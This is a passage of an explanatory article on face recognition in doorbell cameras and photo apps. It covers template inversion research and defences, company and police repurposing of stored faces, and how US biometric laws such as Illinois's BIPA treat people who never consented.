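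Templates from the same network can be compared without translation. If all Ring cameras of a given kind use one network, as seems likely, somebody who had copied two households' libraries in readable form could compare them. Amazon's "database isolation" separates the libraries on its own servers, but it wouldn't prevent someone from comparing the copies.

### How close is this to a stolen doorbell library?

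The researchers made their task easier by using ArcFace and other public networks, which anyone can study. Ring and Google keep their networks private, so a thief who stole only the template database would have no network to test pictures against. An employee, or an intruder who also took the software, would be much closer to the researchers' position.

The photographs were also better than many doorbell pictures. Han and colleagues' average fell from 84% on celebrity portraits to 63% on small news photographs, and even those were taken by press photographers. Belonging to a group that recognition software handles badly gave victims little protection. When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on small sets of older people and people from racial minorities, the success rate fell by about one percentage point at most.

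None of these experiments shows that a thief could rebuild Chris's face from a Ring library. They do show that storing a face as numbers wouldn't by itself keep a thief who also had access to the network from rebuilding it.

### What the defences cost

The obvious defence is to encrypt the templates. Ordinary encryption doesn't reduce accuracy, because the software decrypts a template before comparing it. But Prabhakar and colleagues note that it gives no security if a thief gets the stored key along with the data. This matters more for Ring than for Apple's home system, because Apple doesn't hold the key. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer compare templates while they are still encrypted, but Han and colleagues describe it as slow and say it makes recognition less accurate.

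Another approach is to scramble each template with a secret setting, which the company can cancel and replace after a leak. Han and colleagues attacked three such schemes. Against PolyProtect and SlerpFace, three of the four checking networks accepted at most 16% of the rebuilt faces, although the fourth accepted 50% and 79%. The third scheme, MLP-Hash, did much worse, with 55% to 82% accepted. The researchers used one setting for everybody in that test, so the result may reflect the shared setting more than the scheme. *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* shows that even the stronger schemes are still an open research question.

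Fuzzy extractors aim to protect a face the way a careful website protects a password. The website stores only a scrambled code and checks whether the password somebody types produces the same code. This doesn't work directly for faces, because two pictures of a face never give exactly the same numbers. A fuzzy extractor first smooths out the small differences, so that a new picture of the same person should produce the same code.

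Prabhakar and colleagues broke three versions of an existing scheme in 61% to 99.8% of attempts. Those versions store extra data next to the code to correct for differences, and that data revealed part of the template. The researchers' own version, Snapper-FE, rounds the template to the nearest point on a fixed grid, stores codes for 21 blocks of it and accepts a face if at least four blocks match. Their attacks on Snapper-FE did no better than guessing.

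Recognition became substantially less accurate. On news photographs, the share of genuine matches accepted fell from 94.5% to 89.4%, and the share of strangers accepted rose from 1.2% to 5.4%. Taking several pictures and combining the results by vote improved these rates to over 92% and under 2% in a separate test of 1,000 people.

That could be tolerable for one-to-one matching, such as unlocking a phone, but it would be a bigger problem for a doorbell with 50 people on file. By the formula for wrong names given earlier, a doorbell with a 5.4% false match rate would mistake about 94% of strangers for someone on file, and even a 2% rate would do so for about 64%. The unprotected network would also misname 45% of strangers at its setting, so a doorbell would need a stricter threshold in any case, and would then miss more friends. With separately coded templates, a photo app also couldn't compare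 two stored codes to see whether they belong to the same person.

The last defence is to avoid face templates where the task doesn't need them. A photo app can find beaches and dogs with a general image encoder, a network that describes a whole picture in numbers without being trained to tell people apart. George, Yeh and colleagues at the identity-verification company Persona ran four inversion attacks in *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026). They rebuilt an acceptable face from ArcFace templates in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack, but almost never from the output of four general encoders.

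Some identity information still leaked. With a little extra training, a simple program using the general encoder CLIP recognised about 20% of true matches among celebrities, compared with 94% for ArcFace, with false matches held to about one in 10,000. George and colleagues then removed the directions in which different people's templates differ most on average, and the figure for CLIP fell to 13%. The encoders kept at least 93% of their usual accuracy at classifying ordinary pictures, except one specialised in spotting copied images, which kept about 83% to 85%. The researchers warn that a failed inversion doesn't prove privacy. This method can't protect a doorbell's face library, because the software couldn't recognise Chris without the identity information.

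### Can a face be reset?

Wang and colleagues note, as others have, that a face can't be reissued like a password, so a leak of biometric data is irreversible. But a company that had scrambled its templates could replace them and cancel the old setting, so the stolen ones would no longer work in its system. Switching to a new recognition network wouldn't be enough. Earlier researchers had suggested that it might be, since old and new templates don't match, but Rubab and colleagues found that templates can be translated from one network to another, and call them "transferable rather than revocable".

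The comparison with passwords is also misleading in the other direction. A password protects an account because it is secret, but Chris shows his face at every door he visits. A bank that accepted any picture of him would be open to impersonation even if no template ever leaked. The defence is to check for a live person, and a bank can improve that check after a breach.

A thief with a good likeness of Chris could still use it to find him after the template in his friend's library was replaced, and Chris can't change his face to escape. Aging would help him a little, since ArcFace accepted only a third of Shen and colleagues' rebuilt faces when the comparison photographs came from different ages. Aging matters far less for real photographs. In Razzhigaev and colleagues' tests, ArcFace correctly sorted 98% of pairs taken years apart, so the pictures stored beside the template may be useful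 to a thief for longer than the template itself.

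## Who else can use the stored faces, and for what?

A company's own engineers can reach the faces it stores without breaking into its systems, and so can police with a warrant. Using stored faces for a purpose other than the one they were collected for is called *repurposing*, and the person in the picture rarely hears about it.

### The photo app that trained a face recognition product

Ever was a photo storage app made by Everalbum, a San Francisco company. About 12 million people installed it. In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature called Friends, which grouped users' pictures by face and let them label each group with a name such as "Jane" or "Mom". Other users couldn't see the labels. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, described what the company did next in a complaint, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, announced in January 2021.

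Everalbum turned face recognition on for all users and at first gave them no way to turn it off. From May 2018 it asked users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union whether they wanted the feature, and from April 2019 it asked everyone else. About 300,000 people answered, and roughly a quarter said no.

Nobody asked the friends in the pictures for their consent, but Everalbum's help page told users that having face recognition on meant "that you have the approval of everyone featured in your photos and videos". When the page went up in July 2018, most users had never chosen the setting and couldn't change it, so Everalbum was treating its own default as evidence that its users' friends had agreed.

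The Friends feature ran at first on publicly available software, but Everalbum soon began to develop its own. Between September 2017 and August 2019 it extracted millions of face images from users' photos and combined them with public collections to make four training datasets. Its scripts removed faces that were blurry, too small or duplicated, and people who appeared in too few images under the same tag. Training a recognition network requires pictures sorted by person, so a user who had tagged her mother to find holiday photos had probably done some of that sorting for Everalbum.

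| Dataset | Whose uploads Everalbum left out | What it did with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | No exclusion by place or consent | Tested it and discarded it |
| April 2018 | Users who seemed to be in the US or the EU | Tested it and discarded it |
| June 2018 | Users who seemed to be in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the EU | Sent it to NIST for accuracy testing |
| August 2019 | Users who hadn't switched face recognition on | Used it in Ever and in products for businesses |

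In three of the four datasets, Everalbum also left out faces that its software judged to be under 13. It based its exclusions by place on the uploader's internet address, not on where the people in the photo lived. A woman in Chicago whose cousin in Ohio used Ever could have ended up in the June 2018 dataset, although Illinois has the strictest face data law in the country.

Everalbum compiled its August 2019 dataset the most carefully, and used it to develop the technology it sold to businesses as Paravision, for uses such as security, building access and payments. But the users in the dataset had only agreed to let the app "automatically create albums of you and your friends". Everalbum hadn't asked them about training a commercial product, or asked their friends for any permission.

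Everalbum never gave its business customers the photographs, which limits the harm because nobody at those firms learned what Jane looks like or whom she goes on holiday with. Her complaint is instead that a company used her face to build something she might well have refused to help with, such as a system for deciding who gets into a building.

The FTC's two charges concerned what Everalbum had told its users, and neither concerned the people in the pictures. Everalbum had implied that face recognition was off unless users enabled it. It had also told them that deactivating an account would delete their photos, but until at least October 2019 it kept the photos of everyone who deactivated, about 36,000 users.

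The settlement helped those people anyway. According to the FTC, Everalbum had to delete the photos from deactivated accounts, the face templates of everyone in photos uploaded by users who hadn't expressly consented, and any recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The last requirement matters most for a non-user, because a company can delete a photograph and still profit from a model trained on it. The FTC made the order final in May 2021 by a vote of 4 to 0.

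But the order requires Everalbum to get only the *user's* consent before it makes templates or trains on faces again. If Chris's friend had said yes, the company could have kept Chris's template and used his face to train its next model. The Ever app had already closed by then, in September 2020.

### What the lawsuits say about Meta

Meta has far more photographs of people's friends than Ever did. A lawsuit filed on 4 September 2026 in a federal court in Illinois accuses Meta of using these photographs to develop NameTag, the unreleased recognition feature for its glasses. The plaintiffs are a father and son from Illinois and a father and daughter from California. Their claims have not been tested at trial, and the court had not approved the proposed classes when Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) described the case.

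The complaint makes two allegations about NameTag. The first is that Meta trained and tested the software on Facebook and Instagram images, including pictures of people without accounts. If true, this would repeat the Everalbum case on a much larger scale. The second, as summarized by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), is that NameTag could compare faces seen through the glasses with biometric data that Meta had taken from the same images.

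Using people's photos to identify them would be much worse for them than using the photos to train a network. Training on a photo of Chris makes a network slightly better at telling faces apart, but it doesn't enable the glasses to name him. To do that, somebody has to store his face template with a label and send it to the wearer's phone. If Meta did this with tagged photos from Instagram, a stranger wearing the glasses on a train could learn who he is.

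WIRED couldn't establish whose faces would go into the app's database. According to the lawsuit, they would be the faces of Facebook and Instagram users and their friends. That is plausible given the data Meta has, but nobody has published evidence for it.

The plaintiffs also say that Meta's image generators, Emu and Muse Image, retain identifying information about the faces in their training pictures. They want $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*.

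Meta called the lawsuit "without merit" and said it had been transparent about how it uses people's information to build its AI products. Its spokesman Ryan Daniels had already said in June that the company was not "building a central face database", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*. He added that "nothing has shipped to consumers". A database on each wearer's phone isn't a central one, so his statement doesn't explain where the phone's profiles would have come from.

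Meta has asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a proposed class action over the use of Facebook and Instagram users' facial data to train AI. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta argues, among other things, that the plaintiffs can't show it used their particular photos. Amazon makes a similar argument about Ring visitors. The argument may be legally sound, but only the companies have the records that would show whose photos they used. For example, the details of Everalbum's four datasets came from the FTC's investigation, and an individual user could hardly have obtained them.

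EFF points out that when Meta, then called Facebook, settled an FTC privacy investigation for $5 billion in 2019, it agreed to get consent before running face recognition on users. Like the Everalbum order, that promise was about users.

### What the police can get from Ring

Police might want a face library because a named log of visits could show whether a suspect was at his brother's house on the night of a burglary. Senator Markey asked Amazon whether it shares biometric data, including face recognition results, with law enforcement, either voluntarily or when the law requires it. Ring answered with a link to its law enforcement guidelines.

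Ring said it has no mechanism for giving police access to live video. When it receives a valid and binding legal demand, it tells the account owner before handing anything over, unless the law forbids this or it has clear signs of illegal conduct involving its products. So if detectives demanded the library in which Chris appears, his friend would normally get a warning and could hire a lawyer to object. Chris would get no warning, although the records are about him.

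The promise to give notice also covers only legal demands. In 2022 Amazon told Markey that it had given police Ring recordings without the owners' consent 11 times that year, in what it considered emergencies.

According to Ring's letter, its Neighbors Public Safety Service had 2,723 police departments, 626 fire departments, 43 animal services and 27 agencies dealing with homelessness, addiction, mental health and similar issues in November 2025. Markey compares the police figure with 2,161 in 2022, an increase of about a quarter in three years. The service lets agencies communicate with residents through the Neighbors app, but being on it doesn't mean they can search anyone's faces. Ring says it shares no biometric data through the service.

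Police can also use Ring's Community Requests feature to ask camera owners in an area for footage, and each owner decides whether to send any, as Privacy Guides' *Amazon Cancels Ring Partnership with Flock* (2026) explains. The courier in the video has little say, and the owner may not consider that she has a stake in the decision.

Where a company stores the templates affects whom the police have to approach. A court can compel Amazon to hand over Ring's templates, which are on Amazon's servers. For a newer Nest camera, officers would probably have to go to the household. Apple could not give them anything readable.

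### Could Ring search for one face across every camera?

The face library on one account gives police information about one front door, while a search across all accounts would show them where a person has been. EFF asked whether police could compel Ring to run such a search and whether Amazon had discussed the capability with law enforcement. Amazon answered both questions with a single "No."

Nobody has shown that this answer was false, but it describes how Ring's system worked at the time, and Amazon can change the system. In its question, EFF had pointed out that the capability sounded very much like Search Party, a Ring feature for finding lost dogs.

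Few people had heard of Search Party until Ring advertised it during the Super Bowl in February 2026. When someone reports a lost dog in the Ring app, software looks for the dog through participating outdoor cameras nearby. If the software finds a likely match, the camera's owner gets an alert and can choose whether to contact the dog's owner. The advertisement showed beams spreading out from house after house. Ring's founder and chief executive, Jamie Siminoff, told Pogue in *The Ring Super Bowl Ad* that he would have changed that graphic to show camera owners making the choice.

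Many viewers of Ring's commercial imagined its beams looking for a person. In *The “Search Party” Backfire*, Stromberg (2026) calls the commercial a rare moment of corporate transparency about the surveillance network growing in residential areas. Markey noted that the commercial didn't mention the face recognition Ring had launched two months earlier.

Ring told The Verge that Search Party was "not capable of processing human biometrics", according to DW. But a leaked internal email soon suggested broader plans. In October 2025, shortly after the feature launched, Siminoff wrote to all Ring employees that it came "first for finding dogs" and described a future in which Ring could "zero out crime in neighborhoods", according to 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand Search Party Surveillance Beyond Dogs*. Ring confirmed that the email was genuine, heise online's *Reduce crime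 to zero* reported.

Ring already runs a search for one target across many households' cameras, and owners take part unless they switch it off. It also computes face templates on its own servers for owners who turn on Familiar Faces. Critics fear that Ring will combine the two, but there is no evidence that it has. The email doesn't mention faces, and reducing crime could mean something else, such as alerts about break-ins.

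The fear is still reasonable, because joining them looks like a fairly small engineering job for a company that already holds all the templates. It is less clear whether a court could force Amazon to build such a search. In 2016 Apple refused an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case before the courts settled the question.

Such a search would also return some strangers, as would a search on behalf of someone who wanted his template deleted. A detective with a list of addresses does not know what most of the people on it look like, so he would be slower than a householder to notice a wrong match.

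The backlash did have one visible effect, the cancellation of a different project. In October 2025 Ring had announced that it would connect Community Requests to Flock Safety, a company that sells surveillance technology to police. The two companies cancelled the plan four days after the Super Bowl. Ring (2026) said the reason was the time and resources required, and that the connection had never launched, so Flock had received no customer videos. Siminoff also told Pogue that Ring had no relationship with the immigration agency ICE or any other federal agency and had never given them data.

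### Employees, contractors and hackers

Some of the people who look at private recordings work for the company that stores them. The FTC sued Ring in May 2023 over events that mostly took place before and just after Amazon bought it in 2018. According to the complaint, Ring had at one time given every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, full access to every customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. One employee spent months watching thousands of recordings from at least 81 women's cameras, many of which were in bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague noticed. Ring couldn't say how many others had done the same because it hadn't tracked who opened which videos.

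The FTC also accused Ring of using customers' videos to train its algorithms without proper consent. As with Everalbum, the recordings would have included many people who weren't customers.

Hackers also got into Ring accounts by trying passwords that had leaked from other websites, and Ring's defences against this were weak. According to the FTC, they compromised the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Some used the cameras' speakers to insult and threaten people, including children in their bedrooms.

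Ring paid $5.8 million, which the FTC used for refunds. It also agreed to delete certain old recordings, the face templates made from them, and the models and algorithms it had derived from them. Ring denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems years earlier. It has required a second login step since 2020, so a leaked password alone should no longer be enough to get into an account.

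These events came before Familiar Faces, and the FTC described people watching video, not searching it for faces. With recognition switched on, a similar intruder could open the account's list of familiar people, see their names and pictures, and filter the recordings to learn when each of them visits. An employee with broad access could do this for many households.

Other home camera makers have exposed pictures of faces. In 2022 a security researcher, Paul Moore, found that his Eufy doorbell was sending small pictures of visitors' faces to the company's cloud, although Eufy had advertised local storage and he hadn't turned cloud storage on. Eufy, a brand of the Chinese electronics company Anker, said it needed the pictures for phone notifications. In February 2024 a fault at Wyze, another camera brand, showed about 13,000 customers thumbnails from other people's cameras, and roughly 1,500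 of them tapped to enlarge one. None of these incidents involved a stolen set of named templates, from which a thief might have rebuilt faces.

In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya, had reviewed footage from Meta's smart glasses to label it for AI development. The workers described seeing people undressing, using the bathroom and having sex. Some reportedly saw identifiable faces, although Meta was supposed to anonymise the footage. Buyers of the glasses sued Meta in California in March, according to *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026).

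On 31 August the plaintiffs expanded the case to include people who never wore the glasses but were recorded by them. They argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed can't have agreed to strangers overseas inspecting the footage, because Meta never tells bystanders about it. Meta disputes the allegations and says it will fight them. The plaintiffs' argument fits what Nissenbaum would say about the party photograph, that agreeing to one recipient isn't agreeing to all the others.

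### Photographs that friends put online

Outsiders can compute face templates from public photos online without access to anyone's face library. When Chris's friend posts the party photo publicly, anyone can copy it, then compute and keep a template of Chris's face, even if Chris has no social media accounts.

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of pictures from websites and social networks and built a search engine for faces, which it sells mainly to police. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back matching photographs with links to where they appeared. IAPP's *Lawsuit alleges Clearview AI did not obtain consent to scrape facial images* (2022) describes one of the resulting lawsuits, whose plaintiffs also sued AT&T and several retailers.

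Under a May 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview may never again sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. It also may not sell it to police or other state and local bodies in Illinois for five years, until 2027, but it can still sell to police elsewhere. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a second settlement, which covers people whose faces are in the database. Clearview didn't have enough cash to pay them, so they received a claim to 23% of the company's value, which means they will get more if the company does well. More than 20 state attorneys general objected to this arrangement.

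European regulators have been harsher but have had trouble making Clearview comply. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview says that European data protection law doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in Europe. In Britain, one tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator on the main point in October 2025 and sent the case back.

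Researchers have collected family pictures too. In 2019, a New York Times investigation found parents whose children were in MegaFace, a public dataset for developing face recognition. The University of Washington had built it from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and it held more than four million images of nearly 700,000 people. Many Flickr users were surprised and upset to learn of it from reporters, according to *Public Access, Private Faces*. Some had posted the pictures years earlier under licences that let others reuse them. Such a licence can give a company permission to copy the photographer's work, but it doesn't show that the child in the picture agreed.

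The university later withdrew MegaFace, but that didn't remove the copies that companies and researchers had already downloaded. The law has offered little help to people whose faces are in such collections. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle rejected claims by Illinois residents against Microsoft and Amazon over a different set of Flickr faces, because too little of what the companies did with it happened in Illinois.

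Clearview's customers are mostly police, but anyone can use PimEyes. A user uploads a photo of a face, and the site shows other pictures of that face from around the web. Paying customers can open the pages where the pictures appear. PimEyes says it leaves out social networks and that people should search only for themselves, but it doesn't check whose face a user uploads. It has blocked searches for children's faces since 2023. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings against PimEyes in 2022, but the service has changed owners and countries more than once, which makes it hard to pursue.

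In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes and used the results to find strangers' names, and sometimes their home addresses, within about a minute. The students needed only pictures that were already public, whereas NameTag was meant to work from profiles on the wearer's phone.

The same trick would work at a front door. If a woman doesn't recognise the man in her doorbell's New Faces tab, she can take a screenshot and use it to search for him online. A picture his sister posted may make him easier to find than any face library would. Ring doesn't identify him for her, and Amazon keeps each household's library separate, but neither limit prevents this search.

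A person who asks PimEyes to leave them out of its results has to send it a photograph of their face and a copy of an identity document.

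## Do American biometric laws protect people who never agreed?

If Chris sues over the template in his friend's doorbell, his chances depend mostly on which state the house is in, because Congress has never passed a general law on face data. In 2020 two senators proposed copying the Illinois rules nationwide, but their bill did not pass. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead people, as it did with Everalbum, but its order in that case required consent only from the app's users. Non-users therefore have to rely on state laws, and the strictest is in Illinois.

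### What a company must do in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually called BIPA, covers "biometric identifiers", which it defines as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". It also covers information based on an identifier and used to identify someone. It expressly excludes photographs, so Chris's friend can take and keep his picture without any paperwork.

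Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and get a written release from them or their legal representative. It may not sell the data. It must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the purpose is served or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

If Ring offered Familiar Faces in Illinois, Amazon would need Chris's signature before the first scan. It would also need a stricter deletion rule, because in an occupied house Ring can keep a named profile for as long as the owner leaves it there, which could be well over three years after the person's last visit.

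The act defines a "private entity" to include any individual and has no exception for households, so on its wording Chris's friend might also need his release. In practice, people sue the companies. In employment, a release counts even if signing it was a condition of the job, so a family could require a live-in carer to agree to face recognition before hiring her, although she may be the person least free to refuse.

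Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. The court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or actual damages if they are greater, plus legal fees.

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case about fingerprint scans of staff at the burger chain White Castle, that every scan was a separate violation. The company estimated that the ruling could cost it more than $17 billion. In August 2024 the legislature changed the rule, so that a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits one violation and owes at most one payment. A courier whose face a doorbell had scanned 300 times without consent could have claimed $300,000 for negligence under the old rule, but can claim only $1,000 under the new one. Read literally, the limit covers every doorbell of that make on her route. The amendment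 also made clear that people can sign a release electronically, so a host could get a friend's release by text message.

### Faces in other people's photographs

Companies' first defence was that BIPA excludes photographs. In *Rivera v. Google*, Lindabeth Rivera, who had no Google Photos account, sued because Google had made a template of her face from another person's pictures, which had been uploaded to the service. Google argued that a law excluding photographs must also exclude what software computes from them. In 2017 Judge Edmond Chang disagreed, holding that a face template could be a scan of face geometry whatever image it came from. Under Google's reading, BIPA would hardly apply to photo apps.

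Rivera lost anyway in December 2018. Federal courts can hear a claim only if the person has suffered a concrete injury, and Chang found that Rivera had not suffered one when Google created and kept her template.

A month later the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the amusement park company Six Flags, that a person can sue under BIPA without showing any harm beyond the violation. That helped people in state courts, where the federal injury rule doesn't apply. The dispute with Google continued there, and in 2022 the company agreed to pay $100 million to compensate Illinois residents who had appeared in a picture in Google Photos, whether or not they had an account. This is the clearest example of a company paying non-users over templates made from other people's pictures. It also shows that a company can compensate non-users without a list of their names, since people could come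 forward and say they had been in a photo.

Facebook's users did better in federal court. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that making a template of someone without consent harms the interest BIPA protects, and Facebook later settled for $650 million. Instagram settled a separate case for $68.5 million, according to 9to5Mac. But the Facebook settlement covered only Illinois users for whom the company had stored a template, so their friends without accounts got nothing.

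### The man who never used Facebook

When Clayton Zellmer's friends uploaded photographs of him, Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature made the temporary template described earlier, which the company called a "face signature". His case concerned whether people who appear in friends' photographs without having agreed to face recognition had any claim.

The trial judge, James Donato, had also handled the Facebook users' case. In 2022 he ruled against Zellmer because he thought BIPA couldn't sensibly apply to strangers. Facebook had no relationship with them and no practical way to ask for their consent. Requiring it would put the company in an "impossible position", he wrote, and it would have to abandon the feature everywhere to avoid breaking the law in one state.

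In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning. The act forbids collecting "a person's or a customer's" biometric data without consent, and the judges held that "person" would be pointless if the act protected only customers. Illinois courts apply a law's clear wording even when the results are harsh. So if Facebook collected Zellmer's biometric data without his consent, it broke the law, even if asking him would have been inconvenient.

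That should have been a big win for non-users, but Zellmer still lost. The judges also held that an "identifier" must be able to identify somebody, so a scan of face geometry that can't do this isn't covered, even though the act lists face scans. They then found that Facebook's signatures could not identify non-users.

The main evidence came from Gary McCoy, a Facebook product manager. He testified that the numbers in a face signature revealed no facial geometry, that nobody could reverse-engineer them and that Facebook never stored them, so non-users remained anonymous to the company. Zellmer replied that a signature could predict age and gender and included the coordinates of the face within the photo. The judges thought this was far from enough to identify someone. Knowing someone's gender still leaves about half the population as possible matches, and the software had once matched Zellmer,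 a man, to a woman.

Zellmer also complained that Facebook had published no retention policy for non-users' data. The judges dismissed that claim because a company owes this duty to the public in general, and he couldn't show that the lack of a policy had harmed him in particular.

Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* calls the opinion confusing, with some justification. The judges rejected Donato's worry about practical consequences, but then defended their narrow reading of "identifier" partly with a similar worry, that a broader reading would make Meta give up key services. The blog also points out that data which doesn't identify a person on its own often does when combined with other data. If a friend had typed Zellmer's name in the caption, Facebook could have connected it to the face.

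McCoy's claim about reverse-engineering also looks weaker now that researchers have rebuilt recognisable faces from the templates of several networks. But Zellmer's lawyers didn't offer such evidence, and the judges limited their finding to "the record before us". The same court could reach a different result in a case with better expert evidence without contradicting itself.

Law firms that advise companies still took the ruling seriously. In its review of the year's privacy cases, Perkins Coie called it influential, and Mintz wrote in *String Of Numbers Or Identifier* that it offered face-matching services a plausible path forward.

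### Does the same argument work for a doorbell?

Facebook never compared non-users' faces with each other, so its software would not have linked two different pictures of Zellmer. Home cameras that store unnamed profiles can link a stranger's visits, as Ring's software does using his stored template. It can then distinguish him from everyone else who comes to that door, even if it doesn't have his name.

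It seems to me hard to say that such a template cannot identify anyone.

A fingerprint on a window frame is an identifier even before the police know whose it is. The Ninth Circuit explained that each item on the statute's list can identify a person "in the proper context". A photo library fits that description well if its software looks for the same face again and its owner can type a name beneath it.

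Michelle Wise sued Amazon's Ring under BIPA on behalf of people its cameras had recorded. MediaPost's *Amazon Must Face Biometric Privacy Claims Over Ring Doorbells* quotes the company's defense that "Ring has no way of identifying these unknown individuals", who had no relationship with it. This is a fair point if identifying someone means finding out who they are, since Amazon may have only numbers describing a face and a time of day.

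In August 2022 the judge, John Coughenour, refused to dismiss the case, according to Miller Shah's *Alarm Bells Ring*. He was deciding whether the claim could proceed, so he had to assume that Wise's allegations were true, and he ruled two years before the Zellmer appeal. In January 2024 a federal judge in Illinois also let some BIPA claims over Eufy's cameras proceed. Those plaintiffs said that the cameras used face recognition to tell known people from unknown ones, according to Inside Class Actions' *Illinois Federal Court Partially Dismisses Wiretapping BIPA Claims Involving Home Security Products* (2024).

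The best current test is a case against Apple, because the Photos app groups faces before anybody names them. In June 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel allowed it to proceed as a class action. She described the app's faceprints as numbers that "uniquely identify face images" without attaching a name, according to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026), and added that Apple knows the names and email addresses of its device users. Young's *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, refused to hear Apple's appeal against the class action.

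*Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 30 September Judge Rosenstengel rejected most of Apple's request to end the case. Nobody disputes that Apple had no retention policy for the feature and never asked Illinois users for written consent. Apple argues that it neither collects nor possesses biometric data. The judge held that Apple controls the data it syncs to its own servers despite end-to-end encryption, because Apple can still lock, move or delete that data. She left three questions for trial: whether the faceprints count as scans of face geometry, whether they can single out an individual, and whether Apple controls those that never leave a user's device.

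The meaning of "face geometry" could matter as much as the question about identification. The order describes a network that detects faces without mapping their coordinates, and modern templates don't have to contain facial measurements. The 2008 law may not cover such templates if "face geometry" requires measurements, but it does if the term means any numerical record of a face's distinctive shape and appearance. Judge Chang's reading in Rivera's case points to the broader meaning.

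Samsung has had more success on the question of control. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case brought by owners of its phones and tablets because they hadn't plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. So a company that leaves templates on the customer's device may have no obligations to anyone under BIPA. This sensibly rewards the safer design, but someone in a friend's photo album can then complain only about the friend.

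### Who gets paid, and who is exempt

Chris would get no money from a win against Apple. The original class covered Illinois citizens whose faces appeared in photos on "their own Apple Devices", according to the notice filed by Apple (2020). The three classes that Rosenstengel certified in June consisted of iPhone users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). She has since removed the one whose claim rested only on cropped photos. Friends and relatives in those users' albums are in the same position as Facebook's non-users were, and would benefit only if Apple changed the app.

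Even so, the damages could be enormous. Before the September order, the plaintiffs estimated that the classes included roughly 6.5 million people, which would mean $6.5 billion at $1,000 each or $32.5 billion at $5,000 each. Apple has a reasonable complaint that this is out of proportion to software that mostly sorts personal photos and whose synced data the company says it can't read. The 2024 change limits repeat payments but doesn't adjust the amount to the harm.

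The companies also point to exemptions in BIPA, which doesn't apply to financial institutions covered by a federal banking privacy law or to their affiliates. In the case about AI training on Facebook and Instagram photos, Meta argues that it is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary, according to Law360. The exemption presumably exists because banks already have privacy rules to follow. If Meta's argument succeeded, a payments business could exempt an entire social network, including its photographs of people who had never made a payment. Other technology companies with payment services would surely try the same argument.

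Appeals courts can also overturn settlements. In the summer of 2026, the Seventh Circuit vacated the deal that gave people in Clearview AI's face database a claim to 23% of the company, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. The judges said a representative of the nationwide class should have signalled agreement before the lower court approved such "meager" benefits.

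### Texas and the states that followed

Texas has a similar rule, but only its attorney general can enforce it. Before capturing a person's biometric identifier for a commercial purpose, a company must tell them and get their consent, which need not be in writing. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation.

Texas hardly used its biometric law for years. In 2022 it sued Meta over Tag Suggestions, and in July 2024 it settled for $1.4 billion, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle several Texas cases together. One covered face data from Google Photos and Nest cameras, including the faces of people who had never agreed to Google's terms. The others concerned location tracking and private browsing, so nobody can say how much of the total was for faces. The money from both settlements went to the state. Visitors whose faces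 a Nest camera had scanned got no payment, though the settlement may have helped them by giving Google a reason to be more careful.

Since January 2026, a picture online also doesn't count as consent under Texas law unless the person in it made the picture public. That helps Chris if his friend posts the party photo. The same legislation exempts much AI training, but not systems that a company uses to identify specific people.

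Other states have copied parts of these rules. The table shows what each requires for a visitor's template, setting aside disputes over whether a particular template counts as biometric data.

| State | What the company needs | Who can go to court | Does Ring offer Familiar Faces there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The visitor's written release | The visitor | No |
| Texas | Notice and the visitor's consent | The attorney general | No |
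| Washington | Under its 2017 biometric law, notice plus consent or a way to prevent later commercial use. Under its 2023 health data law, consent unless the visitor requested the service | The attorney general under both, and the visitor under the 2023 law | Yes |
| Colorado | Notice and the visitor's consent | The attorney general and district attorneys | Yes |
| Maryland | Strict necessity for a service that the visitor requested | The attorney general | Yes |

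Washington's older biometric law excludes data generated from photographs and video, so it might not cover face templates made by doorbell cameras. The state's health data law counts biometric data as health data, so it may apply more broadly than its name suggests.

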